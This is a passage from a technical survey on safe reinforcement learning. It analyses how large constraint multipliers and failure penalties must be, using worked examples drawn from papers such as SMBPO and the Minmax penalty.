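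Their experiment shows how loose the crude bound can be. They trained on about 74,000 comparisons, maximising a safety score subject to a minimum helpfulness score. The minimum required the policy to close 70% of the estimated helpfulness gap between the reference policy and the most helpful choice of responses, which left the other 30%, about 0.1, as the margin. The theory caps each reward by the largest fitted parameter norm, about 116, so the crude bound would exceed 1,000. Yet the average safety scores they report all lie between −1.9 and −1.6, and they let the multiplier range only up to 100.

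Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, compared the bound with the true multiplier, λ*. In their problems a learner picks one ready-made controller per episode, so there is a single decision and no discounting. With losses between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/ξ. One task was to fly a simulated quadrotor to a set height while limiting its average overshoot. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised λ* from 0.11 to 6.04. The safest choice of controllers overshot by about 0.44 cm, so the 0.5 cm limit left almost no margin, and the bound at that limit was about 350, nearly 60 times λ*.

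A bound this loose did little harm in their algorithm, which uses it only as a ceiling. In each round, the algorithm looks for the smallest weight on cost that brings the estimated cost down to the limit, and it uses the ceiling of 2/ξ only if no smaller weight is enough. In a second task, which balanced a building's energy use against discomfort, λ* was 0.31. A ceiling of 0.1 left discomfort at almost three times the limit. Ceilings of 5 and 10 gave identical results close to the limit, and a ceiling of 100 raised the energy loss only from 0.101 to 0.104. A designer who used the same bound as a fixed κ would penalize every unit of excess cost by the full bound.

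### Several constraints, long-run averages and no margin at all

With several constraints, the derivation needs one policy that is strictly safe for all of them at once. Each constraint then contributes its own term, and the result limits a weighted sum of the multipliers:

ξ₁λ₁ + ξ₂λ₂ + … ≤ J(π*) − J(π̃)

Latham and Moharrami give this form, again with the unconstrained optimum in place of J(π*). *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) replaces every margin with the smallest one, which is simpler but can be much looser. If the returns differ by 1 and the margins are 0.5 and 0.01, the weighted form gives λ₁ ≤ 2 and λ₂ ≤ 100, whereas the smallest-margin form gives a bound of 100 for both. The smallest-margin form bounds the sum of the multipliers, so its bound is a sufficient penalty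 factor whether the penalty adds up the excesses or counts only the largest.

Buckley and colleagues work with finite problems whose dynamics the algorithm has to estimate from samples. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the sum of the multipliers is

2(1 + ω) / ((1 − γ)ξ)

The ω allows for a small random bonus that the algorithm adds to the rewards. The factor of 2 appears because, in the proof, half of the margin covers errors in the estimated dynamics and a slight tightening of the limits. Buckley and colleagues concede that the largest possible margin is hard to estimate in practice, but any positive lower bound on it will do. With a smaller bound, the algorithm needs more samples, in proportion to 1/ξ².

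They also show how to manage without a strictly safe policy if small violations are acceptable. Loosening each limit by ε′ gives every policy that met the original limits a margin of at least ε′. However, the resulting bound on the multipliers is large. If the final policy may violate each limit by up to ε, their algorithm caps the multipliers at 16/(ε(1 − γ)), which is 16,000 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

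In problems without a discount factor, where reward and cost are averages per step over an endless run, the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, use λ* ≤ 1/ξ for rewards between 0 and 1 (their paper writes γ for the margin). Their algorithm keeps a running total of past violations and penalises further ones more steeply as the total grows, up to a slope of 2/ξ. The factor of 2 keeps this maximum slope at least 1/ξ above λ*. Their bound on total violation depends on that gap, for the same reason that κ should not be just above λ*. They assume that the designer knows the margin but not the policy that attains it, though in practice a designer would normally learn the margin by finding such a policy.

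*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* drops the margin and instead assumes strong duality, meaning a zero duality gap and a finite multiplier that attains it. A strictly safe policy guarantees strong duality, but strong duality can also hold without one. If the limit in the one-state example is 0, no policy is strictly safe, because no policy has a cost below 0, and the margin bound would require division by zero. Each unit of cost still earns one unit of reward, so the threshold is still 1. But the assumption guarantees only that the multiplier is finite, so it doesn't give a designer a number to use for κ.

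### Why the bound transfers badly to deep reinforcement learning

The derivation relies on a zero duality gap, which may not hold when the policy is a neural network. The formula can then give a penalty that is far too small, as in the two-step problem from the previous section, where the agent must use the same θ for both decisions. The best permitted return is 0.01, and the policy θ = 0 has zero return and satisfies the limit by a margin of 0.1. The formula therefore gives a penalty of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, but the threshold is 1.1. Using the unconstrained optimum in the numerator gives 10, which is enough in this problem but not in every problem, since some nonconvex problems have no finite exact penalty.

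A bound in the original units can also be wrong for the numbers that the algorithm actually optimises. Programmers commonly divide advantages by their standard deviation in each batch of data to keep the size of the updates steady. Suppose they divide the reward terms by σ_R and the cost terms, including the current excess over the limit, by σ_C. The multiplier is a rate of return per unit of cost, so the change of units turns it into

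λ′ = λ · σ_C / σ_R

With σ_R = 2 and σ_C = 0.1, a multiplier of 1 becomes 0.05, so a designer who kept the original bound would set κ to 20 times the value needed. If the standard deviations were swapped, λ′ would be 20 and the same bound might be too small.

The conversion also changes from batch to batch. In a one-step problem where a collision has a cost of 1 and happens with probability q, the standard deviation of the cost, σ_C, is √(q(1 − q)). As the agent improves and q falls from 10% to 0.1%, σ_C falls from 0.3 to about 0.03. If σ_R stays at 1, a fixed κ of 5 on the normalised scale corresponds to a penalty factor of about 17 in the original units at first and about 160 later, roughly a tenfold increase.

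Rescaling the cost advantages but not the current excess changes the constraint. With σ_C = 0.1, an update has to remove only a tenth of the excess to satisfy the rescaled constraint, and a policy below the limit can use only a tenth of its remaining allowance.

Even without normalisation, a bound for the whole problem need not hold for the separate multiplier of each update in a method such as P3O. Suppose a delivery robot gets urgent and routine jobs equally often. On any job it can take a risky shortcut, which has a cost of 1 and earns a reward of 5 if the job is urgent or 1 if it is routine. If the limit on expected cost is 0.6, the best policy takes the shortcut on every urgent job and on 20% of routine jobs, for a return of 2.6. Any extra allowance would go to routine jobs, which earn 1 per unit of cost, so λ* = 1. Never taking the shortcut earns nothing and stays 0.6 below the limit.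 The margin bound is therefore 2.6/0.6, or about 4.3, so κ = 4.5 is provably sufficient for the whole problem.

Suppose that the current policy takes the shortcut on 80% of urgent jobs and 45% of routine ones, for a cost of 0.625, and that one update can change each probability by at most 0.03. Cutting the routine shortcuts to 42% lowers the cost only to 0.61. To reach 0.6, the robot must also give up some urgent shortcuts, which earn 5 per unit of cost, so the multiplier of this update is 5. With κ = 4.5, the update raises the urgent probability to 83% and lowers the routine one to 42%, which leaves the cost at 0.625. The cost first falls at the seventh update, and the policy first meets the limit at the ninth. The bound was correct for the policy at the end of training, but it did not keep the earlier policies within the limit.

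If the current policy is further over the limit, the update may have no multiplier. A policy at 90% and 50% has a cost of 0.7, and the lowest cost within reach of it is 0.67. No reachable policy meets the limit of 0.6, so there is no margin to put in the formula, and raising λ lowers the best value of the Lagrangian without bound. The penalised objective still has a maximum, which is at the reachable policy with the lowest cost if κ is above 5. With κ = 4.5, the maximum is at 93% and 47%, where the cost is still 0.7.

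### A limit in every state

Some designers want a limit that holds in every state, not only on average. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* requires Q_C(s, a), the expected future cost of taking action a in state s, to stay at or below a limit in every state. Each state then has its own multiplier λ(s). The method averages reward and penalty over stored states and uses the same κ for all, so κ must exceed the largest λ(s). A state that is rare in the data does not need a smaller κ, because its rarity scales down its reward and penalty equally.

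The margin bound applies state by state if every state has a strictly safe choice and the problem in each state has no duality gap. Pandit and colleagues prove their guarantee for per-state limits, assuming that in every situation the learner can meet, some choice stays at least ξ below the limit. They suggest that in control this choice is usually a known safe fallback controller. The smallest margin in any state determines the bound. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 999 of 1,000 equally common states have a margin of 0.1, but the last has a margin of 0.001, the crude bound is 1,000. For a limit on the average over the same states, it would be about 10.

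Close to danger, the true multiplier can grow without bound too. Suppose the agent chooses an acceleration a, which earns a reward of a and adds a² to the expected future cost. If the state leaves room for an additional cost of ξ, the best choice is a = √ξ and the multiplier is 1/(2√ξ). The multiplier is 5 when ξ = 0.01 and 50 when ξ = 0.0001. It goes to infinity as ξ approaches zero, even though the agent could still meet the limit by not accelerating. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* uses a fixed κ of 5, which would be too small in every state with ξ below 0.01, because the agent would choose a = 0.1 and exceed the limit.

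In a state where every action breaks the limit, such as when a car can no longer stop in time, no finite κ can enforce the limit. A large κ can still make the agent choose the action with the lowest cost. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* reports that λ(s) may tend to infinity in critically dangerous states, which causes numerical problems for methods that optimise with multipliers. Its method starts with the action chosen under the penalty and adjusts it in up to 20 small steps that lower the predicted cost.

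## How large must a penalty for entering unsafe states be?

A failure penalty is large enough when the most rewarding way to fail has a lower return than the least rewarding way to stay safe. The agent discounts the penalty over the steps between its mistake and the failure, so the required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. Two papers turn this comparison into formulas, both of which assume that the agent must never fail and that the dynamics are deterministic.

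### States from which failure is unavoidable

Massiani and colleagues define the viability kernel as the set of states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. Every state outside it is either already unsafe or irrecoverable. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from its top speed of 20 metres per second, so a car heading for a wall at top speed is outside the kernel once it is less than 40 metres away.

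The designer does not need to know where the kernel ends. Thomas and colleagues ask the designer to specify only the states that count as safety violations, because identifying the other irrecoverable states would require knowledge of the dynamics.

The designer does need an upper limit on the time to failure. The car takes longest to crash if it starts just under 40 metres from the wall at top speed and brakes all the way, which takes almost four seconds. That is 40 steps if the controller makes ten decisions per second, and 200 steps if it makes fifty. With γ = 0.99 per decision, discounting reduces the penalty to 67% of its original size in the first case and 13% in the second. Raising the rate from ten to fifty decisions per second without adjusting γ therefore requires a penalty about five times as large.

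In some models the time to failure has no upper limit. Suppose a tipping robot doubles its distance from the point of no return at every step and hits the ground when that distance reaches a metre. If it starts a millimetre past the point, it falls after ten steps, and if it starts a micrometre past, it falls after twenty. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a limited time conflicts with the smooth models common in control engineering, including a model of walking in which some falls take infinitely many steps. They argue that these models are useful for control but unrealistic at the border of the kernel, since real walkers do not take forever to fall.

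### A bound from the range of rewards

In Thomas and colleagues' formulation, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays C at every step from then on. Let H be the time to failure, counted from the action that makes failure unavoidable. After that action the agent can collect the highest reward, r_max, for at most H steps, so its return is at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

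An agent that stays safe collects at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, for a return of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The unsafe action is worse whenever the first expression is smaller than the second, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed these values:

| Time to failure H | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 193 | 0.65 |
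| 100 | about 37,600 | 1.7 |

Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it receives the penalty at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 on entry, and at γ = 0.9, a penalty of 193 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of 1,930.

Only the gap between −C and the ordinary rewards matters. If the designer adds 1 to every ordinary reward, the required C falls by 1, because an agent that fails also loses the extra 1 at every later step. With rewards between 1 and 2, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the bound is negative, so the agent needs no penalty. Many simulated robot tasks include an "alive bonus", a constant reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks so that the task reward would not already encode the safety objective.

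The lemma has a small counting error. H must include the fatal action, but the formal assumption starts counting one step later, from the irrecoverable state that the action leads to. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot can either wait for a reward of 0 or step onto a ledge for a reward of 1, collect another 1 there, and then fall. The shorter count gives H = 1, so the lemma requires C > 0.11. With C = 0.15, the discounted penalties total 1.5 at the time of the fall, and stepping onto the ledge scores 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 1.5 = 0.685. Waiting scores 0, so the robot steps onto the ledge and falls. Counting from the action gives H = 2 and C > 0.23, which is enough to prevent this. Adding one step to the time measured from the irrecoverable state corrects the formula.

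### A bound that separates safe rewards from unsafe ones

Massiani and colleagues charge p once, on failure, and treat rewards inside and outside the kernel separately. Let T be the time to failure counted from the first state outside the kernel, and let R_out be the highest reward available outside it. From any state outside the kernel, the agent's return is then at most

R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − p·γ^T

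The first term is the most reward the agent can collect before and at failure. The second is the penalty after the longest possible delay.

Next, let V_min be the return that the best safe policy achieves from the least favourable state in the kernel. Let R_unsafe be the highest immediate reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_safe the lowest for an action that does. Every unsafe action scores less than every safe one if p is greater than

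p* = [ R_out · (1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_unsafe − R_safe)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Dividing by γ^T makes the bound grow exponentially with the time to failure. This p* can still be far above the threshold penalty, because the condition compares the best unsafe action in one state with the worst safe action in another, although the agent only chooses between actions in the same state.

A designer who knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would set R_out and R_unsafe to 1, and R_safe and V_min to 0. For H = 10 and γ = 0.99 (T = 9), this gives p* = 11.6, compared with a one-off equivalent of 10.6 from the bound in the previous subsection. For H = 50 and γ = 0.9, the two values are 1,931 and 1,930. In both cases the difference is exactly 1, which is the reward that Massiani and colleagues let the agent collect in the failure state itself.

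The formula for p* is much more useful when the designer knows something about the task. For example, if no reward is negative and no unsafe action earns any reward, then p* is zero or less, so any positive penalty is sufficient however long the failure takes.

Every penalty above p* also works. Raising p lowers the scores of policies that fail but does not change the scores of safe policies, so once the best safe policy scores higher than every failing one, it continues to do so at any larger p.

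### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues give an example in which a robot drives along a shelf. It loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 unit per unit of time while it falls, then breaks when it hits the ground. Time is continuous, and rewards are discounted with a time constant τ, so a reward that arrives τ later keeps 37% of its weight. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a τ of about 100 steps.

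Take τ = 1, a shelf of length 1 and a speed of 0.2. From the near edge, the drive to the far end lasts 5 units of time and has a return of −0.993. A fall that lasts T earns 1 − e^(−T) and then costs p·e^(−T). Falling is the worse choice if

p > 1.993·e^T − 1

The threshold is 4.4 for T = 1, 39 for T = 3 and about 44,000 for T = 10. Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the threshold only up to a point. For T = 1, the threshold falls from 59 at τ = 0.2 to 4.2 at τ = 1.5, then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. With a large τ, the agent also gives more weight to the whole costly drive to the far end, which makes staying on the shelf less attractive.

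Massiani and colleagues conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. If the penalty applies when the robot crosses the edge instead of when it lands, the threshold for T = 3 decreases from 39 to 1.9, even if the robot still receives its reward for falling. The threshold stays below 2 for longer falls.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, explain when such an early penalty is valid. It must be zero for every action that keeps the agent in the kernel, and every path from the kernel to failure must incur it at some point. The edge of a shelf is easy to identify, but in most tasks the designer would have to learn where the kernel ends.

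Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, trained a classifier to predict the probability that an action leads to an unsafe state, and subtracted λ times that probability from the reward at every step. Their lower bound on λ assumes that the risk rises linearly along any path to failure. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a 100-step path that starts with no risk, λ must exceed 5.3 if the proof includes only the penalties after the risk passes 50%. It must exceed 18 if the proof includes only those after 90%. By the same comparison, a single penalty at the end of the path would have to exceed about 170.

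The proof assumes that safe paths incur no penalty, but a learned classifier cannot ensure this. If the classifier assigns some risk to a safe action, a larger λ also penalises that action more, so the guarantee that every larger penalty works no longer holds.

### Rewards that make failure attractive

Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that fires a thruster towards or away from its planet. Its task is to settle at a fixed distance, and it fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They divided the satellite's possible positions and speeds into a grid of about 120,000 states, set γ to 0.6 and computed every state's value under several reward functions.

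| Reward function | Failure penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at the target distance, 0 elsewhere | Any positive value |
| 1 near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, and a charge for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward function also rewards a satellite for passing the target so fast that it cannot avoid failing later. A penalty of 111 is much larger than a reward of 1, but discounting at γ = 0.6 reduces the penalty to 3.1 if it comes seven steps later. Collecting the reward at every step would give the satellite a discounted total of at most 2.5.

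The third function penalises the speed and thrust a satellite may need to return to safety, so the satellite can lose less reward by failing early than by recovering. The figure of 136 is the penalty at which every state in the kernel has a higher value than every state outside it. This condition is stricter than safe behaviour requires, so a smaller penalty might be enough in practice.

Their advice on reward design follows from the formula. Rewards can raise the required penalty only if they are positive outside the kernel or negative inside it. A designer who rewards progress towards a goal should therefore check whether an agent that can no longer avoid failure could still collect the reward. Negative rewards for time or energy use can also raise the required penalty, because agents inside the kernel receive them too. The kernel is seldom known exactly, but engineers sometimes know a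 region that certainly lies inside it, and they can confine the positive rewards to that region.

With no task reward, any positive penalty gives every state in the kernel a value of zero and every state outside it a negative value. A designer could use this to find the kernel's border first and choose the task reward afterwards. But the difference in value can be very small. With a penalty of 1, the best unsafe action in the satellite example has a value only 0.0054 below zero.

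### When some risk is allowed

As the one-state example showed, a failure penalty cannot enforce a risk budget above zero. Massiani and colleagues' version of that example adds discounting. The agent either waits or, with probability θ, takes a rewarding action that leads to failure. With γ = 0.1, its discounted return and its discounted risk are both 0.1θ, so a risk budget of 0.01 allows θ = 0.1. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so the penalised objective is

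0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

With discounting, the policies tie at p = 10 instead of p = 1. Every θ then scores zero, so the optimal policies include the right one, the fully safe one and the one that always fails, which uses ten times the budget. The objective does not include the budget of 0.01, so if the designer raised it to 0.05, the agent's scores would stay the same even though the correct θ would be 0.5.

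The difficulty is general, because a randomised policy can be optimal for an ordinary reward only if the actions it mixes score equally, and then every other mixture of them scores the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example without failure states. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

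The solution is to choose between the two available moves at random, which divides the time equally among the three places. No fixed reward for visiting the regions makes this policy the unique optimum. If the reward is 1 at the base and less in each region, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If the reward in a region is more than 1, the agent goes to the region with the higher reward and stays there. If the reward is 1 in all three places, every policy is optimal.

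*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) still uses reward penalties when the budget is above zero, but its bound guarantees only that the policy stays within the budget. The method adds information to the agent's state and penalises runs whose total cost reaches the limit. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the best return is at most 10 higher than that of a policy that never incurs the penalty. A penalty of 10/(0.05 × 25) = 8 per unit of cost in runs that reach the limit then keeps the probability of reaching it at or below 5%. The policy may still be too cautious. In Massiani and colleagues' example, a single failure has a discounted cost of 0.1, which exceeds the budget of 0.01, so a large penalty on runs over the budget would make the agent always wait and give up the return that the budget allows.

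### Random dynamics and random policies

Random disturbances also weaken the result. Massiani and colleagues expect it to still hold if the designer replaces the kernel with the set of states from which the agent can stay safe no matter what disturbances occur. In some tasks no such state exists, and every policy carries some risk.

Suppose a delivery drone earns 10 on a fast route with a 2% chance of crashing, 1 on a slow route with a 1% chance, and nothing on a third route with a 0.9% chance. The fast route is best for penalties below 900, the slow one between 900 and 1,000, and the third one above 1,000. Raising the penalty keeps changing the policy, until the drone gives up all its reward to cut its crash risk from 1% to 0.9%. Massiani and colleagues expect penalising failure to harm optimality in such tasks. They suggest a risk budget instead, although their own example shows that a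 fixed penalty cannot enforce one.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random dynamics in an appendix, but its central inequality has no usable solution. They call an action safe if the agent can afterwards keep its probability of ever failing below some level m, and irrecoverable if it cannot. They assume that an irrecoverable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. In the worst case, the safe action incurs the penalty with a probability close to m, while the irrecoverable one incurs it with probability q after a delay. Raising the penalty C favours the safe action only if qγ^H is greater than m. This condition never holds because, as they note, q cannot exceed m. With rewards between 0 and 1, m = q = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, their formula gives C > 1.2, but no nonnegative C satisfies the inequality from which they derived it.

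Many algorithms also make the policy random. The widely used soft actor-critic adds a bonus for varied actions, scaled by a number α called the temperature. Every action then keeps some probability, so no finite penalty gives exactly the constrained solution. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that a finite penalty can still bring the policy arbitrarily close to that solution. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state of the kernel is safe.

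The one-state example shows the size of the effect if the limit is zero and the risky action counts as the failure. The agent takes the risky action with probability

1 / (1 + e^((p − 1)/α))

The harmless action is more likely than the risky one for any p above 1. To bring the risky action's probability below 1%, p must exceed 5.6 at α = 1 and 10.2 at α = 2. Bringing it below 0.1% at α = 1 requires a p of only 7.9. The sufficient penalty in the paper's proof likewise grows in proportion to the temperature α, but only logarithmically as the permitted probability shrinks.

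An engineer can avoid the remaining risk by having the deployed policy always take its most likely action. In the paper's tests of such policies on a simulated one-legged robot with a fixed failure penalty, higher temperatures made the robot more resistant to random disturbances of its actions, but in some training runs it learned to stand still.

### What changes with a neural network

In Massiani and colleagues' proof, the values inside and outside the kernel are independent. Once p is above the threshold, raising it lowers the values outside without changing those inside. A neural network uses the same weights for both, so training it to predict a very low value just outside the border can also lower its predictions for safe states nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safe and optimal behaviour in this case. Large penalties also create large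 training targets, which can make learning unstable.

Small penalties cause a different problem by requiring the network to detect very small differences in value. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) derives a lower bound on such a difference for a network that learns how dangerous each state is. The learned danger value of an irrecoverable state exceeds the minimum by at least a fraction γ^H of the full range, where H is the time to failure. For γ = 0.9 and H = 50, that fraction is 0.5%, which ordinary prediction errors could easily hide.

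### Recomputing the penalty during training

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). After each episode, SMBPO refits several neural networks that predict the robot's next state and reward. It then recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. SMBPO trains the policy on real data and short simulated runs, and sets the value of any unsafe state to −C/(1 − γ). Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent also estimates its penalty, called the Minmax penalty, while it learns.

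The designer still has to choose H. Thomas and colleagues used H = 10 and γ = 0.99 in all their experiments, after finding that an H of 10 worked slightly better than 5. H also sets the length of the simulated runs, so a larger, more cautious value lets the networks' prediction errors accumulate over more steps.

The calculated penalty, C, is much more sensitive to the lowest reward than to the highest. If observed rewards range from −1 to 5, C is about 1.6. A new high of 8 raises it to about 2, while a new low of −4 raises it to about 5. The bound assumes that a safe agent might receive the lowest reward forever, so one unusually bad step can make C too large. Early in training, C may be too small because the agent may not yet have seen the worst rewards.

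The safety theorem applies to a more cautious algorithm than the one used in the experiments. The theorem assumes that the set of predicted next states contains the true one, and that the algorithm evaluates each action by the worst prediction in the set. Thomas and colleagues instead averaged over the predictions, because using the worst one made the agent too conservative and harmed exploration. They also built SMBPO on soft actor-critic, whose policies give every action some probability, including unsafe ones.

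They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. An episode ended at the first violation, which was the head touching the ground for the cheetah and a fall for the other three. Averaged over five training runs per task, SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of four safe reinforcement learning methods that do not learn a model of the dynamics, with a fraction of their violations. The same model-based algorithm with C = 0 learned about as quickly but caused more violations, so the penalty itself helped reduce them. Zhang and Guo later reported that their method performed comparably to SMBPO on simulated robots.

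The comparison methods needed more tuning. For one of them, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, Thomas and colleagues tried coefficients of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and chose 1,000 for the hopper and cheetah and 1 for the ant and humanoid.

They also ran SMBPO with C fixed by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent's rewards rose more slowly.

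## Can an agent estimate the penalty it needs while it learns?

An agent can set its own failure penalty from the rewards and value estimates it collects in training. Agents that did so failed far less often in experiments, but the resulting penalty isn't guaranteed to produce safe optimal behaviour. Nangue Tasse and colleagues derived a formula for one that is, called the Minmax penalty. The quantities in the formula are impractical to measure, so their algorithm uses a rough substitute.

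The formula allows random dynamics, unlike the bounds of Thomas and colleagues and of Massiani and colleagues. The designer also doesn't have to supply a time to failure. But the definition of safety is weaker, because a policy counts as safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state, even if that probability is not zero. The theory covers undiscounted tasks in which an episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. It also assumes that an agent that never reaches either has an infinitely negative return, so an agent never gains by stalling.

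### Diameter and controllability

The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability C measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, take the starting state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. The Minmax penalty then replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with

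R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/C }

R̄ is a reward, so a more severe penalty is a more negative number. The reasoning is similar to that for the margin bound. A riskier policy can earn at most R_max − R_min in extra reward per step, for about D steps. From some starting state, it also raises the probability of failure by at least C. The penalty therefore outweighs the extra reward once C times the size of the penalty exceeds (R_max − R_min)·D.

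Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states. From the start s₀, action a₁ leads to s₂ and from there to the goal s₃, while action a₂ leads straight to the unsafe state s₁. Every step has a reward of −1. An action taken in s₀ has the other action's effect with probability p, and an agent in s₂ stays there with probability p.

When p = 0, the safe route takes two steps and scores −2, while a₂ ends the episode at once and scores R̄. The agent therefore behaves safely only if R̄ is below −2. The formula gives the same threshold, (−1 − 0) · 2/1 = −2, because R_min is −1, D is 2, C is 1, and R_max is 0, since an episode that has ended earns nothing more. If R_max were −1, the reward of every actual step, the formula would give a penalty of −1, which is too mild.

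For other values of p, the true threshold is 1 + 1/(1 − p), because going to s₂ takes one step and reaching the goal from there takes an average of 1/(1 − p) more. The penalty for entering s₁ must exceed this total.

| p | D | C | Minmax formula | True threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −2.11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.33 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | −10 | −2.67 |
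| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | −12.5 | −11 |

As p approaches 0.5, the two actions become equally risky and C approaches zero. The penalty given by the formula then grows without limit, although a penalty just above 3 would be enough.

The definition of C also needs correcting. The paper states that C = 1 in deterministic tasks, but its definition covers every pair of different policies, including pairs that are equally safe. If a robot can go round a table safely on either side, C is zero and the formula divides by zero. Excluding pairs of equally safe policies fixes this, and the proof that the penalty is sufficient still holds.

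### A sufficient bound, not an exact one

According to the 2023 theorem, the optimal policy is safe if the reward at every unsafe state is below R̄ and unsafe if it is above R̄, whatever the task's rewards. Together, these results would make the Minmax penalty the exact threshold for every task.

The first part is correct if C is repaired and the range of rewards includes zero. The second is false. In the chain at p = 0.1, the safe action is optimal with a reward of −2.3 for entering s₁, which is milder than the formula's −2.5. The second part also fails at p = 0 if the last step into the goal has a reward of zero. The safe route then has a return of −1 and a penalty of 1.5 deters the agent, but R_min, R_max, D and C are unchanged, so the formula still gives −2. Massiani and colleagues' satellite is a similar case in a discounted task, since any positive penalty was enough under one reward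 function.

The mistake is a sign error in the proof of the second part, which assumes that the optimal policy is safe and looks for a contradiction. One line multiplies (R_max − R_min) · D/C by the optimal policy's probability of failure minus that of another policy. This difference cannot be positive, because the optimal policy is assumed to be safe, but the next line replaces it with the positive number C. A term on the smaller side of the inequality that was at most zero becomes positive, so the stronger inequality does not follow. The paper also reports that near p = 0.5 a penalty of 1/C, half the size of the formula's, still produced safe policies. It interprets this as evidence that controllability matters more than diameter, but the result contradicts the theorem.

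The formula's R̄ is not even the mildest reward that works for every reward function within the given range. In the chain with p = 0 and rewards anywhere from −1 to 1, the formula gives −4, but any value below −2 works for all of those reward functions, because the safe route never scores less than −2 and the unsafe one ends after a single step.

In a later poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. Diameter (D) and controllability (C) only give a lower and an upper bound on it. Because the penalty is a negative reward, the lower bound is the more severe penalty and the one that is sufficient for safety. They add that D and C can be learned by evaluating policies, but that finding the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The paper's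 code repository, *geraudnt/rosarl*, still describes the penalty as a strict upper bound. The abstract of the journal version, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), does not claim exactness and presents the learning algorithm as the contribution.

### The same bound with discounting

Nangue Tasse and colleagues leave discounted tasks to future work, but note that such tasks can be converted into undiscounted ones. The usual conversion ends the episode harmlessly with probability 1 − γ after each step. An episode then lasts at most 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, which bounds D. If failure comes H steps after the mistake, the agent reaches it with probability of about γ^H, so C is about γ^H as well. The size of the penalty becomes

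(R_max − R_min) / ((1 − γ) · γ^H)

This has the same exponential growth as the bounds in the previous section. A long delay before failure means low controllability here, because the mistake changes the probability of failure less.

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 50, the result is about 1,940, close to the single penalty of 1,930 that Thomas and colleagues' bound implies. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the result is about 111, while their bound implies 10.6. Their figure is much lower in the second case because it includes the future rewards an agent forfeits by failing. With γ = 0.99 and a short delay, those rewards already deter most failures.

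### What the algorithm tracks

Computing D and C directly would require the outcome of every policy from every state. With 20 states and four actions there are about a trillion deterministic policies. The algorithm in the 2023 paper avoids this by rewriting the formula as (V_min − V_max)/C, where V_min = D·R_min and V_max = D·R_max, and then replacing both values with estimates that the agent already has. At every step, the agent:

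1. updates the lowest and highest rewards it has seen, both of which start at 0;
2. updates the lowest and highest values it has recorded, counting both these rewards and its own estimate V(s) for the current state;
3. sets R̄ to the lowest recorded value minus the highest, or to the lowest reward if that is smaller;
4. if it has just entered an unsafe state, replaces the reward with R̄, and then learns from the step as usual.

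Any reinforcement learning method that estimates values can use this. The designer has to mark the unsafe states but has no new setting to tune.

It makes two approximations that the theorem does not. It sets C to 1, and it takes V_min to be the lowest value estimated for the policy the agent is learning. In the theorem, V_min is the worst return any policy could get, which is usually much lower.

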